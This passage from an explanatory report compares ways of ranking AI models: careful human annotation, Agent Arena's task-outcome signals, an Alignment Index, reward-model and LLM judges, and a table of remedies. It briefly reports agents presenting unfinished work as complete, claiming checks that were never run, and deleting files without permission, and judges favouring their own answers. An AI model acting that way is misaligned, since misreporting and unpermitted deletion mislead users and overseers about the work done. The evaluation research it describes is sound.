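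The longer answer won 51.05% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Wang and colleagues credit the criteria, the written reasons and the shortness of the replies. The short replies may explain the result by themselves, since models had to answer in one to three sentences and the median difference in length was 3 tokens. The replies also had no formatting that could influence the choice. On Arena, by contrast, one answer may be a paragraph and the other a page with headings.

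To find out whether criteria and reasons reduce the preference for length, researchers would need to show annotators long answers and require only half the annotators to give reasons. Social Arena had no such comparison group. Its procedure also failed to remove a small bias toward the second answer, which won 43.6% of comparisons while the first won 39.2%, a gap too large to be chance.

Careful judges also disagreed often. All three annotators gave the same verdict in 39% of cases, and all three differed in 8%. If they had picked at random from the four options, all three would have agreed in 6% of cases. Some disagreement is natural in questions about tact.

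The annotators cost $132,400, or about $7.50 for each of the 17,676 votes. At that price, the votes behind Arena's November text leaderboard would have cost about $69 million. Detailed judgement is therefore practical for a few models and a fixed set of questions, but not for hundreds of models that change every month.

### Measuring whether the work succeeded

Arena has also begun to measure what happens after a model answers. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. People use the agents for real work, and in one week gave them 160,480 tasks, most often writing code. Arena (2026) lists the five signals Agent Arena used at launch.

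| Signal | What counts in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user presses the approve button at the end of a task |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaint |
| Steerability | The user corrects the agent and accepts the fix |
| Command recovery | The agent gets past its own failed commands quickly |
| Tool errors | The agent does not call a tool that doesn't exist |

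Users do not choose the model that runs their task. Arena assigns one at random, as in a medical trial, and estimates each model's effect on each signal:

Effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a randomly chosen model

If users approve 70% of tasks done by one model and 62% across all models, that model's effect is 8 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight and averages the effects across signals to get the overall score. Random assignment matters because people with difficult jobs might otherwise pick the strongest model, which would then fail more often and look worse than it is.

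This is closer to how researchers check analysts against later profits, but only the last two signals come from the computer's records. The first three still depend on what the user thinks. Arena reports that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete. A user who doesn't notice will approve the work, just as a voter approves a confident wrong answer. A pleasing answer is less likely to affect the computer's records, but those records cover little. An agent can run every command without an error and still put the wrong totals in a spreadsheet.

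How a measure is defined also affects the result. The original steerability signal measured only how well an agent responded to corrections. Suppose model A needs correcting in 10 tasks out of 100 and fixes 8 of them, while model B needs correcting in 40 and fixes 34. B scores 85% and A scores 80%, although A leaves 2 users dissatisfied and B leaves 6. Arena later changed the measure to cover every turn it can judge, because the newest models needed fewer corrections and were getting no credit for it.

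In October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It covers failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks that were never done. The record of a session can show whether an agent ran a program's tests, which a web-based fact-check can't. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones.

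Serious failures may be too rare for a precise ranking of models. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. A failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions would then appear about three times per model, and of two equally safe models, one could easily have one case and the other six by chance.

### AI judges in place of voters

Human votes take time to arrive, and careful ones are expensive. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before people have voted on it. As Arena (2026) describes it, AutoEval takes a real prompt with its two answers and replaces one of them with the new model's answer. A reward model trained to predict votes then scores both answers. The difference becomes a fractional vote, so a lead of one point on the reward model's scale counts as about 73% of a win. Arena combines these artificial votes with people's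 votes on other models to calculate the rating.

Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The AutoEval scores correlated highly with the scores from live voting, which is good evidence that AutoEval can save time. The correlation is not evidence that the scores measure quality, because a model that predicts votes well will also reproduce voters' bias toward long answers or a confident tone. Voters' tastes also change, and the reward model cannot reflect changes that came after its training data.

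General-purpose AI judges, which are not trained on Arena's votes, differ from human voters in what they favour. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six of these judges with people's votes on up to 5,000 Arena prompts. People favoured long and creative answers more than any of the six judges did, while the judges favoured bold text more than people did. The differences were not statistically significant on technical prompts, but the sample of those prompts was small.

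Maia Polo and colleagues also showed that as few as 20 to 320 human judgements can bring an AI judge's verdicts closer to people's. This is an inexpensive way to predict votes better, but it could make the judge worse at measuring correctness, since it partly teaches the judge to favour long answers as much as voters do. Correcting the judge against experts' verdicts would avoid this problem, but experts cost more.

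AI judges also favour their own answers, choosing them 70% more often than people do in Arena's study. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, for example, the model itself would choose them in 68%. A ranking that relied on one company's model as judge could therefore give that company a large advantage.

The 70% figure, however, uses people's votes as the standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that earlier studies could not test this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. When a judge and a voter disagree about a calculation, the judge may be right. Distinguishing bias from better answers requires tasks with known answers, because votes alone don't show which answer is correct.

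AI judges do badly where the criteria are subtle. Wang and colleagues gave four AI models 152 comparisons from Social Arena that experts had also judged. The models matched the experts' verdict 43% to 45% of the time, compared with 84% for a human annotator. Their reasons matched the experts' in at most 25% of cases, compared with 76% for people. The annotators had an advantage because they had trained on the same criteria as the experts, but the gap is very large.

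An AI judge is more likely to judge quality well when it can test the work. In November 2026 Arena described a method in which an AI agent operates an application, as a user would, before judging it. Training a model on this feedback alone raised its score by 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of battles against its earlier version. The gain suggests that voters notice when software works, although the agent may also have responded to an application's appearance.

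### What each remedy fixes and what it costs

The table also includes three remedies from earlier sections: style control, the factuality weight, and the use of unchanged models to track voters' standards.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking analysts by results | Fame and personal service win votes | Luck, entry rules and a reward for risky calls |
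| Ranking on expert prompts | Easy questions hide differences between strong models | Fewer votes, from people who may not be experts |
| Verified voters with known backgrounds | Repeat voting and an unknown electorate | Slower to collect; voters still favour long answers |
| Weights chosen by the user | One average has to serve every purpose | Wider margins of error; mistaken votes still count |
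| Detailed criteria and written reasons | Hasty judgements | About $7.50 a vote in Social Arena; untested on long answers |
| Style control | Length and formatting win votes | Can remove real merit, and misses other kinds of style |
| Factuality weight | Voters miss false claims | Errors by the checkers, and a reward for safe statements |
| Unchanged reference models | Voters become harder to please | Can hide a real decline in how well a model meets people's needs |
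| Outcomes of real tasks | Voters judge before they see results | Depends on definitions, and partly on users' approval |
| AI judges trained on votes | Human votes arrive slowly | Copy voters' biases |
| General-purpose AI judges | Human judgement is expensive | Favour their own answers and miss subtle criteria |
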